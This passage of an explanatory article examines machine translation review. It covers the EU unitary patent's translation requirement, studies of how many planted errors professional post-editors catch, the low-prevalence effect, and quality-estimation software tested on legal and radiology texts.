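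The human translation has no legal effect either. Only the patent in its original language does, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in its *Judgment of the Court of Justice (Grand Chamber) of 5 May 2015* (2015). The accused company uses the translation to learn what it is supposed to have infringed. If the translator makes a mistake, the lawyers can check the English original, but the judge who read YR's letter had only the translation.

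The Unified Patent Court (UPC), which hears these disputes, takes a similar approach to certificates. The UPC Court of Appeal (2024) explained that when the UPC requires a translation, the translator has to certify it only if a party challenges its accuracy, or if the court or a specific rule demands a certificate. But in a ruling summarised in IPPT's *Article 49*, the appeal judges held that machine translations were not sufficient for a party that needs translations to follow the statements and evidence in its own case.

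### A translation that nobody checks

During a transitional period, the owner must also file a full translation with every request for unitary effect. A patent written in French or German needs an English translation. The owner of a patent written in English may choose any other official EU language, even Spanish, although the patent has no effect in Spain.

The recitals give two main reasons for the requirement. It makes every unitary patent available in English, the usual language of technological research, and it provides high-quality human translations for training the EPO's software. The translations were therefore meant to help make the requirement unnecessary, which works only if people actually produce them.

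In *Do I need to file a translation of the European patent*, the European Patent Office (EPO) reminds owners that they should not use automated means to translate, but it doesn't check whether they do. According to the same page, the EPO makes sure that a translation has arrived but doesn't check its accuracy or ask for a certificate.

Lawyers disagree about whether that reminder has any legal force. *Unitary patent translation compensation scheme*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, reads the recital as forbidding machine translation. *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that none of the regulation's articles forbids it. The guide adds that the EPO considers Patent Translate's output sufficient for registration, though only the Court of Justice could settle the matter. The recital also leaves unclear whether post-editing is allowed, since a translator who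 corrects a machine draft uses both software and human judgement.

Owners had filed more than 86,000 requests by March 2026, according to the European Patent Office's *Select Committee commends strong Unitary Patent uptake and SME engagement* (2026). Nobody knows how many of the translations are human work. If many owners filed Patent Translate's output, training on those files would reinforce the software's mistakes. The EPO could check this at little expense by running a sample of patents through its software and looking for filed translations nearly identical to the output.

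Competitors can read the filed translations in the public register. The European Patent Office's *Correction* explains that owners may ask to correct mistakes. But according to the Office's *Translation*, an owner who later has to narrow the claims doesn't need to file a new translation. The register may therefore contain a translation of claims no longer in force.

### The dates

The regulation could apply from 1 January 2014 at the earliest, but only once the agreement creating the UPC had entered into force, which happened on 1 June 2023. The evaluations and the expiry date are counted from that day.

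| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2029 | First expert evaluation of machine translation |
| June 2031 and June 2033 | Further evaluations |
| 1 June 2035 | The requirement lapses, if it hasn't ended earlier |

The expert committee will consist of representatives of the EPO and of organisations for users of the patent system, with no seat reserved for a translator. The regulation calls the committee independent, but the EPO develops the software that the committee will judge, and many users are patent owners who would save money if the software passed.

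The committee can't end the requirement itself. After each evaluation, the European Commission must report to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission may also propose ending the transitional period early. The regulation doesn't specify who would adopt such a proposal, but presumably the Council would.

There is little public sign of preparation. In November 2025 the European Patent Office promised to support the committee "in due time", but did not describe a test. It had already concluded that the translation arrangements had proved themselves, because the machine translations are frequently updated, cover every official EU language and are in "massive daily use". These reasons don't show how accurate the translations are. Use alone didn't show that for the counter app in California's courts either, though they used it for nearly six years.

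The European Patent Office's account of a March 2026 meeting of the states that supervise the unitary patent doesn't mention the evaluation. It does mention a forthcoming Commission report, but that report is a separate review of the whole unitary patent system. It was due by June 2026, according to the office's *EPO’s review of the Unitary Patent system*.

The Council based the twelve-year limit on a 2012 forecast that, given the state of the technology, high-quality machine translation could not take longer than that to develop. *Could machines be closer to taking over the world (of patent translations)*, by the patent attorneys at Reddie & Grose, suggests that legislators probably expected the system to be running within ten years. If it had started on the earliest possible date, the first evaluation would have been in January 2020 and the requirement would have expired on 1 January 2026.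 A delay in setting up a court postponed both by more than nine years, while the software kept improving. A time limit based on a forecast about technology should run from the date of the forecast.

### Infringing in good faith

Suppose the English patent claims a valve that opens "at no less than 60°C", and the Lithuanian machine translation omits the "no". A Lithuanian manufacturer designs a valve that opens at 70°C, believing the patent covers only temperatures below 60°C. The valve infringes the patent, because only the English wording counts.

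The regulation gives the manufacturer some protection. If the owner claims damages, the court must consider whether the manufacturer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing before it received a proper translation. This applies particularly if the manufacturer is a small or medium-sized company, an individual, a non-profit organisation, a university or a public research body. The court should also consider the patent's original language and, during the transitional period, the translation filed with the request. If the owner had filed a correct Lithuanian translation, the manufacturer's claim not to have known would be much weaker.

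The article on good faith doesn't mention machine translation, so the manufacturer would have to persuade the court that relying on it was reasonable. The owner could reply that a company about to manufacture thousands of valves should have paid someone to read one English claim. Even if the manufacturer won that argument, the regulation doesn't guarantee lower damages, and a court could still order the company to stop selling the valve. Spain complained that the consequences of good faith were too vague. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that leaving them open lets judges assess each case individually.

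There is no similar protection against the opposite mistake. If a bad translation made the claim look broader than it was, the manufacturer might abandon a legal product. The owner would have no reason to sue, so nobody would order a human translation and the error would probably never be discovered.

Still, it makes sense to wait for a dispute before paying for most patent translations. Translating 86,000 patents into all 23 other official languages would require almost two million translations, and few patents lead to a lawsuit. When one does, the accused company has a strong reason to ask for a translation, and money can repair much of the harm. By contrast, a patient who misreads a translated instruction about blood thinners may bleed before anyone questions the translation. Waiting is also safer when both sides can consult an authoritative original, which exists for a patent but not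 for an unrecorded conversation at a court counter.

### What "high quality" would have to mean

The regulation doesn't define "high quality", so the committee will first have to decide what readers need the translations for. An engineer looking for ideas can tolerate clumsy sentences and perhaps a few wrong ones, but a manufacturer deciding whether its product infringes needs the exact limits of the claim. In patent claims, "comprising A and B" normally covers a product that also contains C, while "consisting of A and B" does not. A translation that confused the two could be fluent and otherwise correct and still lead the manufacturer to the wrong decision.

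The committee could test this by describing some products to engineers and asking whether each one falls within a patent claim. Some engineers would get a machine translation of the claim and others a human one. A patent lawyer would read the original to determine the right answers. If engineers with the machine translation made no more mistakes than those with the human one, the software would be good enough for this purpose.

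The committee could also have specialists compare machine-translated claims with the originals. If they checked 300 randomly chosen claims in a language and neither found nor missed any change of meaning, the committee could be about 95% confident that the meaning had changed in fewer than 1% of claims in that language. At ten minutes per claim, this would take 50 hours per language, or 1,150 hours for translation from English into the 23 other languages. That is much less work than tens of thousands of full translations. The committee should choose the pass mark before it sees the results, because the EPO and patent owners would both benefit from a pass.

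It would also need human translations as a benchmark. The committee would have to commission these rather than use the translations that owners have filed since 2023, because nobody checked those and some may be machine translations.

Another difficulty is that the regulation requires high quality in "all the official languages". *Translating the Unitary Patent II* (Kluwer Patent Blog, 2014) reported that patent officials from Hungary, Finland and the Czech Republic called the EPO's machine translations "rather bad" and possibly "useless". One of them doubted that the statistical software of the time would ever work for Finnish. Today's software is far better, though its quality still varies by language. On a strict reading, the test would fail if Maltese alone fell short, and owners of German patents would have to keep paying for English translations.

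Those English translations would not help Maltese readers. The rule for English patents doesn't help them much either, because owners choose the language of the translation and have no particular reason to choose the one that software handles worst. It would be better to end the requirement one language at a time and direct the remaining human translations to the languages that software still translates poorly. This would help the readers who most need it and give the EPO training material where its software is weakest.

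### If some languages still fail in 2035

The human translation requirement will lapse on 1 June 2035 even if every evaluation of machine translation is negative. Spain raised this risk when it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the regulation, arguing that nobody could be sure machine translation would work in a field where accuracy is so important. The court agreed that there was no guarantee, but refused to annul the regulation on that ground because no guarantee was possible.

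Most readers of the weaker languages would lose little when the requirement ends in 2035, because they already depend on machine translation for most patents. A Lithuanian reader, for example, has had to rely on it since the system began, unless the owner of an English patent happened to choose Lithuanian. People who read English but not French or German would lose more, though the EPO would still publish the claims in English. The more serious problem is that companies will have relied on the software for six years before the first evaluation is due.

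Without a fixed end date, the requirement could continue long after it had stopped being useful, because a committee might never agree that machine translation was good enough in every language. But the deadline weakens the test, since owners who dislike paying for translations only have to wait, and the regulation does not penalise the EPO if its software fails. The Council could keep the deadline as the default but allow an extension for any language that had failed the latest evaluation.

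The right to a human translation in a dispute and the protection for good faith have no end date. A published failing grade for Lithuanian machine translation would help the valve manufacturer show that it had honestly misunderstood the patent. Patent owners who expected competition in Lithuania might then pay for a good translation even if no rule required it.

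## How many planted errors professional post-editors correct

Hospital and court rules on reviewing machine translation depend on a qualified person finding the dangerous mistakes by comparing the text with its source. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) put 13 critical errors into machine translations and gave the texts to professional post-editors. Those who worked without software help corrected 44% of the errors, while those who saw suspicious words highlighted on their screens corrected 60% to 63%.

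### Thirteen errors in 51 documents

In the main task, 24 freelance translators edited machine translations of the same 51 documents, about 6,800 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Half worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Almost all had more than two years' experience and regularly did post-editing. NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, produced the drafts.

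The researchers then planted errors in the same 13 places in the drafts in both languages. In one Dutch sentence, they deleted "geen" (no) from "geen significante verschillen" (no significant differences). The sentence was still fluent, but the medical study it described now appeared to have found significant differences when it had found none.

Each translator joined one of four groups of six, three per language, with fast and slow workers spread evenly. One group saw plain text. The others saw highlights on words that might be wrong, which came from three sources:

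- **Human editors.** Three other professionals had already edited the texts, and the highlights marked whatever at least two of them had changed.
- **Trained software.** A quality estimation program, which predicts where a translation's errors lie without needing a correct version to compare it with, had learned from errors that people had marked.
- **The model's own uncertainty.** The researchers ran NLLB ten times with random parts of it switched off, and highlighted the words whose probability varied most.

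The table gives the percentage of editors in each group who corrected each error. With six people in a group, 17% is one person.

| Planted error | No highlights | Human editors | Trained software | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 67 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Swapped numbers | 17 | 50 | 67 | 33 |
| Wrong acronym A | 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Wrong acronym B | 0 | 58 | 25 | 50 |
| Wrong acronym C | 0 | 58 | 25 | 50 |
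| Wrong acronym D | 17 | 33 | 33 | 17 |
| Removed negation | 50 | 33 | 50 | 33 |
| Reversed verb | 67 | 83 | 83 | 67 |
| Wrong term | 67 | 50 | 83 | 83 |
| Wrong name | 50 | 83 | 83 | 67 |
| Name translated literally | 50 | 50 | 67 | 83 |
| Title translated literally | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Added text | 100 | 100 | 50 | 83 |
| **All 13** | **44** | **63** | **60** | **60** |

(Six people can't produce 58% or 25% on a single error, so the researchers presumably gave half marks for some corrections.)

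All six unaided editors missed the errors in acronyms A, B and C, which were in the same document, two of them in the same sentence. Only one editor corrected acronym D, and only one noticed the swapped numbers. An editor can see without medical training that letters or digits in a translation differ from those in the source. But acronyms often change legitimately between languages, so an editor who notices a difference may assume it is legitimate.

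Unaided editors corrected the six errors in numbers and acronyms only 17% of the time, compared with 67% for the other seven errors. A simple program that listed every number and acronym appearing in only one of the two texts would probably have exposed the wrong number and all four wrong acronyms. If the editors had then corrected those five errors and done no better on the rest, their overall correction rate would have risen from 44% to 76%, higher than with any of the highlights. The program would also raise false alarms, and it would miss the swapped numbers unless it checked their order.

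The removed negation is more worrying because checking a list of numbers can't reveal it. Half of the unaided editors restored the "no". Both kinds of software highlighted the spot in both languages, yet only five of the 12 people who saw those highlights corrected the error. When a word is missing, software can highlight only the words around it, which are correct.

### What highlighting changed

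Editors often missed errors that were highlighted. Highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked every planted error in both languages, but the editors who saw them still missed 40% of the errors. The human highlights marked only about two-thirds of the errors, yet the editors who saw those missed slightly fewer. The human highlights didn't mark acronym B in either language, but that group still corrected it 58% of the time, while the unaided group never did. Perhaps highlights elsewhere in a sentence make people read the whole sentence more carefully, or perhaps that group contained more careful people.

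The benefit also did not extend reliably to NLLB's other mistakes. Other translators later annotated a sample of 148 segments, and found this many major errors:

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | 55 | 39 |
| After editing, no highlights | 19 | 24 |
| After editing, highlights from human editors | 6 | 32 |
| After editing, highlights from trained software | 28 | 30 |
| After editing, highlights from the model's uncertainty | 42 | 18 |

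The edited figures are averages for three people. None of the three kinds of highlight did better than plain text in both languages, so buying highlighting software based on the planted-error results alone would be rash.

Most editors said the highlights hadn't influenced their work or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and only one person who saw the human highlights thought they made the job easier. The highlights didn't make people consistently faster either. If the improvement on planted errors was real, most of the people it helped didn't notice. A hospital therefore can't rely on its translators' opinions of whether a checking tool works, and it should be equally wary of their estimates of how many errors they miss.

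The 44% figure is rough. If one unaided editor with an average score had caught all 13 errors, the group's rate would have been 53%. The errors were also artificial, and some, such as translating the title of the video game *The Last of Us*, would not count as critical in a hospital. But if only the wrong number, the swapped numbers, the reversed verb and the removed negation count as critical, unaided editors still corrected only 50% (12 out of a possible 24).

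NLLB, the translation model that Sarti and colleagues used, is more dated than their study. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) compared systems across 54 languages using an automatic error score from 0 (best) to 25. The same version of NLLB scored 6.9, Google's Gemma 4 scored 3.3, and human translations scored 3.0. Sarti and colleagues also chose documents that were difficult for NLLB, so that there would be enough errors to highlight. Their editors therefore had far more to correct than someone reviewing a current system's output would.

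### What is left after one reader, and after two

If software makes *e* critical errors per 1,000 pages and reviewers correct a share *d* of them, *e*(1 − *d*) errors remain. If *e* is 10 and *d* is 0.44, 5.6 errors remain. If *d* rises to 0.61, roughly the share corrected with highlighting, 3.9 remain.

Better software can reduce errors more than review does. A system that made five errors per 1,000 pages instead of 10 would leave fewer errors without review than the worse system leaves after it. Reviewing the better system's output would reduce the five errors to 2.8, if reviewers remained as good at finding them. An institution that spends heavily on reviewers and little time on choosing its software may therefore be prioritizing the less effective measure.

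The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers add. In the study of French abstracts described earlier, Minder and colleagues found that the translation group had made 26 correct passages incorrect, and the subject experts had done so with 33. The full expression is *e*(1 − *d*) + *n*, where *n* is the number of new critical errors. For a well-translated page, *n* could be larger than *e*(1 − *d*).

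Adding a second reader helps less than it would if every error were equally easy to find, because people tend to overlook the same errors. If each reader misses 56% of errors and all errors were equally easy, two readers together would miss about 32% (56% of 56%). Some errors are harder to find than others, so two readers would miss more than that, and the second would spend much of the time finding errors the first had already found.

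The unaided editors can be paired in 15 ways. Averaged over the 13 planted errors, both editors missed the error in 39% of these pairs.

| Readers | Left out of 10 errors, if all were equally easy to find | Left out of 10, from the editors' results |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Two | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Six | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The second reader removes 1.7 errors instead of the expected 2.4. Six readers would be very expensive and would still leave nearly a quarter of the errors, because no editor caught the three acronym errors. These figures come from pairing Italian editors with Dutch ones, since the published results combine the languages. They also assume that the second reader works independently of the first. In an office, the second reader usually receives a text that a colleague has already corrected, and may trust it.

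Radiology has the same problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showing that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. In translation, *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) tested human translations that professionals revised once and different professionals then revised again. It measured quality with a penalty score, where lower is better. From English into German, the score went from 3.79 to 3.53 after one revision and 3.70 after two. From Chinese into English, it went from 2.05 to 1.91 and then 1.82. The second revision was not a statistically significant improvement on the first in either case.

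When Liu and colleagues had a language model revise the same human translations into German, major errors fell by 28%, compared with 3% when a person revised them. When GPT-4 had written the draft, major errors fell by 4% after human revision but rose by 9% after revision by the language model. A second check is more useful when the checker tends to miss different errors from those the previous translator or reviser missed. This is one reason to favour California's practice of having a bilingual lawyer read a court form after two translators have worked on it.

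### Real errors in real drafts

Researchers know where all the planted errors are, but they first have to find the errors that software makes by itself. Minder and colleagues annotated the output of three commercial systems, then checked what happened to each error. Across errors of every severity, the translation group corrected 194 of 358 (54%), and the subject experts corrected 255 of 353 (72%).

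A 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes of post-editing from English into Italian in a business reported a higher figure. Editors corrected 85% of all errors in the raw output, but many errors of meaning survived while errors of fluency declined, probably because an editor can find a fluency error by reading only the Italian. A detection rate for all errors may therefore be much higher than the rate for errors that could hurt someone.

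Human translations contain errors too. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) gave ten in-house translators at an insurance company documents in which half the segments came from software and half from professional translators. They told the translators that software had produced everything. The translators reported something missing in 19 of 631 human segments and 18 of 636 machine segments, and wrong terminology in 8% of the human segments and 11% of the machine ones. No difference in reported errors was statistically significant in any of the three language pairs.

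Nobody counted the errors these translators missed, and people who expect software errors may report more of them. The translators also had 90 minutes for 150 segments, or 36 seconds each, and three of the ten did not finish. Still, the results make it harder to justify a rule like the US hospital clause, which requires a second reader for a machine draft but not for a human one.

People seem to read machine and human translations differently. In Liu and colleagues' German test, post-editors changed 68% of GPT-4's segments but 35% of the human translator's, although the human translation contained more major errors (263 to 211). Liu and colleagues suggest that the editors overlooked errors in the human text because its patterns were familiar. If so, people may also overlook more errors in machine translation as it becomes more like human writing.

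### Paid for fifteen minutes

Liu and colleagues estimate that post-editing costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch, reasoning that it takes less time. But in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) found that translating from scratch was not significantly slower than post-editing. They had 15 professionals edit Czech output from 13 systems and translate some passages from scratch, and then had 17 other professionals revise the results.

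Translating took 6.0 seconds per word, and post-editing averaged 5.8, ranging from 4.1 to 8.3 depending on the system. At those speeds, a 250-word page takes 25 minutes to translate and about 24 to post-edit. If post-editing is paid at 60% of the translation price, the post-editor earns as much for that page as a translator earns in 15 minutes. To match a translator's hourly income, the post-editor would have to finish each word in 3.6 seconds, faster than the average for any of the 13 systems.

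Post-editing can produce better translations than translating from scratch. The revisers rated the severity of the errors they found, and the average per sentence was 0.83 for one system's unedited output, 0.28 for that output after post-editing, and 0.61 for translations from scratch. Post-editing that system's output took 8.0 seconds per word, a third longer than translating from scratch, but one system isn't enough to show that the extra time made the difference.

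Several translators in Sarti and colleagues' experiment brought up these conditions without prompting. One wrote that post-editing leaves a translator "less in touch with the texts" and is often badly paid. Another thought that using it to cut costs lowers quality. The experiment showed no clear link between an editor's speed and how much they improved the text. But it compared naturally fast editors with naturally slow ones, which is only weak evidence of what happens when a client hurries an editor. A hospital could test that by planting errors in work it pays for by the word and in work it pays for by the hour.

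### Whether better software hides its mistakes

Better translation might make the remaining errors harder to catch because they read more naturally. Castilho et al. (2017) compared neural systems with the statistical ones they replaced. Professional translators judged the neural output more fluent and marked fewer errors in it. But results were mixed for errors of meaning, such as omissions, additions and mistranslations.

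*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) reports the most direct test, in which 28 Japanese students of English corrected Google's neural translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. In 2014, 43 similar students had corrected the older statistical translation of the same passage.

| | Statistical, 2014 | Neural, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
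| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Share corrected | 78% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the newer system's errors, but their final texts contained fewer than half as many errors. Yamada reports in the conclusion that the drop in the correction rate was not statistically significant, and with just ten errors in one passage, it could easily reflect one or two difficult sentences. In one of these, an Apple executive "turned to" the company NeXT, which the system translated into Japanese as "moved to". The Japanese sentence read naturally, and most students left it unchanged. In another, Jobs was "credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the draft he became a member. Many students noticed this mistake but replaced it with another, writing that he had invested money.

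Liu and colleagues' results with professionals show a much larger drop. Human post-editing reduced major errors by 41% in a middling system's German output, but by only 4% in GPT-4's. These are net changes that include any errors the editors introduced, so they are not detection rates. Applied to the error counts in the drafts, these percentages leave about 276 major errors in the middling system's edited output and 202 in GPT-4's. GPT-4's output had 211 major errors before editing, fewer than the middling system's had after editing.

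In both studies, better software made review less productive and the final text more accurate. People who want to keep human review sometimes cite the lower productivity, and people who want to end it cite the greater accuracy. Neither study followed critical errors in hospital or court documents, where the few errors that remain matter most.

### Searching for something that is rarely there

Better software also makes errors rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Research on this began when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators missed signals. In 1948 he reported experiments in which people watched a pointer for occasional double-length jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Breaks may help. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 history of this research, describes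 an early experiment in which people responded more and more slowly over 40 to 50 minutes but improved after an interruption.

Experiments on the prevalence effect are a closer match for translation than radar monitoring is, because they let people search each image at their own pace. A mistranslated sentence stays on the page until the reviewer moves on, whereas a radar signal disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for X-rays, which remain on the screen for as long as the radiologist wants.

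In the best known of these studies, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30% (reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Trained professionals miss targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Distraction may explain much of this. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 members of the public, concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. A reviewer's attention could easily drift after thirty pages about parking and visiting hours with no errors.

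But if errors become rarer, fewer can get through even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 images, Wolfe's searchers would miss about 35 of 500 targets when targets were common, but only three of 10 when they were rare. Sarti and colleagues' unaided editors already missed 56% of errors, so any system that cuts critical errors by more than 44% would leave fewer of them even if the reviewers stopped noticing anything. The danger is that an institution will assume its reviewers are as effective as before and use that assumption to justify translating riskier documents.

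None of the post-editing experiments above tested the prevalence effect on translators. Yamada changed the software, as did Liu and colleagues, which altered both the number and the kind of errors. A proper test would plant the same critical errors in two versions of a text, one with many other mistakes and one otherwise clean, and give each version to a different group of professionals. If the group with the clean version caught fewer of the critical errors, rarity would be the likely reason. The experiment would cost little more than Sarti and colleagues' did, and hospitals could use the result to judge whether their reviewers are likely to miss more critical errors as the software improves.

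### Planting errors on purpose

Airports already test their baggage screeners with planted targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

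Becker and colleagues studied whether such tests also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one in ten of the real images contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra images containing a T into 250 real ones, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the real images, and false alarms did not increase.

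In later experiments where students had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted images contained it. The planted images seemed to work by making students expect that letter, rather than through the feedback. Planting wrong dates might therefore do little to help a translator notice a missing "not". A hospital would need to plant wrong doses, lost negations, swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms, preferably copied from mistakes its software has made.

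Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared two readers per image with one reader who also received many planted targets, with the same workload in both cases. People searched for 22.8 seconds before deciding an image was clear when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. Readers who received planted targets found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and it was unclear whether they had become any better at telling targets from non-targets. A false alarm in cancer screening frightens a patient and leads to more tests. In translation, it usually results in a needless query or a changed word, which does less harm as long as the change is correct.

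An institution could run such tests as follows:

1. Take copies of translations that it has already checked and released, so that a missed test error can't reach a patient.
2. Put one realistic critical error into each copy.
3. Mix the copies into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers should know that tests exist, but not which documents they are.
4. Record whether the reviewer corrects the error, and show them the answer afterwards.

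Adding one test document with a planted critical error for every ten real documents would give reviewers 10% more to read. It would also make errors far more common in what they read. If one in 100 real documents had a critical error, about one in ten of all the documents they reviewed would have one.

The tests would also let the institution estimate how many real errors it is releasing. Suppose reviewers correct 22 real critical errors in three months and catch 44% of the planted ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, there were about 50, and about 28 got through. Without the tests, the 22 corrections might have looked like proof that review was working. The institution could check that the planted errors are realistic by having another translator search a sample of approved documents for missed errors.

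A hospital would need a fair number of planted errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them. If reviewers caught 44 of 100, their true rate would probably be between 34% and 54%. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be more than twice as wide, so a hospital that scored individuals monthly, as the airports do, would often penalize reviewers who were just unlucky. Pooling results across reviewers and looking at which errors they missed would work better. If everyone misses the acronyms, a program that checks acronyms might help, but more training for one translator won't.

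## Using software to choose which translations a person checks

A reviewer with 1,000 pages of good machine translation spends most of the time on pages that contain no serious error. Quality estimation software predicts how good each translation is, so an institution could send the ones with the lowest predicted quality to a person and release the rest unread. The remaining dangerous errors would be in translations the software didn't flag, or in translations it flagged but where the reviewer missed the error.

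### From a sentence to a score

Quality estimation software receives the source text and the translation, but no correct version to compare the translation with. COMETKiwi, a widely used program, converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates a score. Its developers trained it on translations that people had scored, adjusting it until its scores came close to the human ones. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two newer Google programs, both retrained versions of a language model. One predicts a score, and the other lists the errors with their severity. A simpler method is to ask a general language model such as GPT to score the translation.

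A score for overall quality can miss the errors that matter in a hospital. COMETKiwi was trained mainly on news and Wikipedia, and *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) reports how it scored other kinds of text. COMETKiwi gave 85.91 to a German sentence with the right seven-digit number and 85.57 to the same sentence with a wrong one. It did worse on an English sentence with a blank to fill in, giving 78.89 to the faithful German translation and 84.20 to one with an invented word in the blank.

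To use the scores, an institution picks a threshold and has a person check every segment that scores below it. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) illustrates this with ten made-up segments, six of which contain errors.

| Send to a person if the score is | Segments reviewed | Faulty segments among them |
|---|---|---|
| 93 or lower | 3 | 2 of 6 |
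| 95 or lower | 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 99 or lower | 8 | 5 of 6 |

The sixth faulty segment scored a perfect 100, so a reviewer would catch it only by checking every segment. A person who picked eight segments at random would find 4.8 of the six faulty ones on average, almost as many as the five found using the scores.

The usual measure of such software is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen faulty text gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 1 means the software ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten segments form 24 pairs of one faulty and one sound segment. The scores rank 11.5 of these pairs correctly, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.48.

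Garland and Berger also tested real software on real translations. On English-to-German output, a GPT-based evaluator had an AUC of 0.83 for the weakest of three translation systems and 0.69 for the strongest. They suggest that better systems make subtler errors, which are harder for software, and perhaps for people, to detect.

Garland and Berger recommend choosing the threshold by weighing missed errors against needless reviews. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless review, an institution should keep sending more texts to reviewers as long as the additional texts include at least one faulty text for every ten that need no correction. This assumes that reviewers fix every error they are sent, though Garland and Berger note that users can adjust for human mistakes. If reviewers correct only 44% of errors, sending them a faulty text justifies only 4.4 needless reviews instead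 of ten, so the institution should send them fewer texts.

### Radiology reports in Heidelberg

In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of screening on 310 real radiology reports from Heidelberg University Hospital. They used DeepL, without a glossary, to translate the reports from German into English. Eight radiologists, six of them still in training, compared the translations with the German, scored them from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and corrected anything they thought was wrong. All eight read the same 30 reports, and the other 280 had one reader each, which made 520 evaluations.

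The radiologists rated the translation good or excellent in 65.2% of evaluations, and poor or unusable in 11.2%. Some errors changed the diagnosis or the anatomy. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which roughly means increased sclerosis (hardening of tissue), as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. In another report, it replaced a joint within a finger or toe with the joint at the base of a toe. A reader might notice the wrong disease from context, but a report that names the wrong joint still reads normally.

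The radiologists agreed on the scores only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.078.

The eight radiologists agreed much more on corrections. Seibold and colleagues compared the corrected versions using BLEU, the measure of shared words and phrases that Orange County's court used, and the average was 83 out of 100. That score partly reflects how much of the draft the radiologists left alone, because they all started from the same one and two readers who changed nothing would have scored 100. Several radiologists often corrected the same mistake, though in different words, which is stronger evidence of agreement.

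The researchers then tested whether software could identify the reports that needed review, defined as those that at least one of the eight radiologists had rated poor or unusable (18 of the 30 shared reports). They tried several automatic measures, including a quality estimation program and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1. AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, and none was significantly better than chance.

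The radiologists' disagreement may explain much of this failure. If each of the eight had given a low rating to a random 11.2% of reports, about 61% of the reports would have received at least one low rating. That is 18 out of 30, the same number the researchers found. The 11.2% comes from all the evaluations, so the rate for the shared reports might differ. Still, software can't be expected to predict which reports one strict radiologist will rate low. Even the amount of text that the radiologists had changed, which the researchers tested as a comparison, did not predict the low ratings. A perfect tool would still have sent 60% of the reports to a person, so it would have saved less than half the work.

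When the researchers required low ratings from at least two radiologists, eight reports counted as faulty. The two language models did much better under this stricter definition, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77, while the other automatic measures remained close to chance. But Claude's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.96. Garland and Berger suggest testing with at least 50 faulty and 50 sound texts. The Heidelberg study had 18 faulty and 12 sound reports, or eight and 22 under the stricter definition. The study gives hospitals no basis for trusting these tools to release reports, but it is too small to show that the tools don't work.

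Seibold and colleagues also trained a model to find passages that a radiologist would change, using the corrections to the 280 other reports and artificial errors such as a swapped left and right. They tested it on 601 short overlapping passages from the shared reports. Its AUC was 0.731 for passages that at least six of the eight radiologists had edited. This means that, given one such passage and one that fewer radiologists had edited, the model would rank them correctly about 73% of the time.

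This result is better than the one for screening whole reports, but the model predicted edits rather than low ratings, and radiologists edit clumsy phrases as well as dangerous ones. The researchers call the model a research-stage tool and have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers work faster or miss fewer errors.

### Doctors who can't read the translation

Quality estimation could also help someone who doesn't know the target language decide whether to use a translation. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested this with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions into Chinese, choosing many that were likely to be mistranslated. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could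 do.

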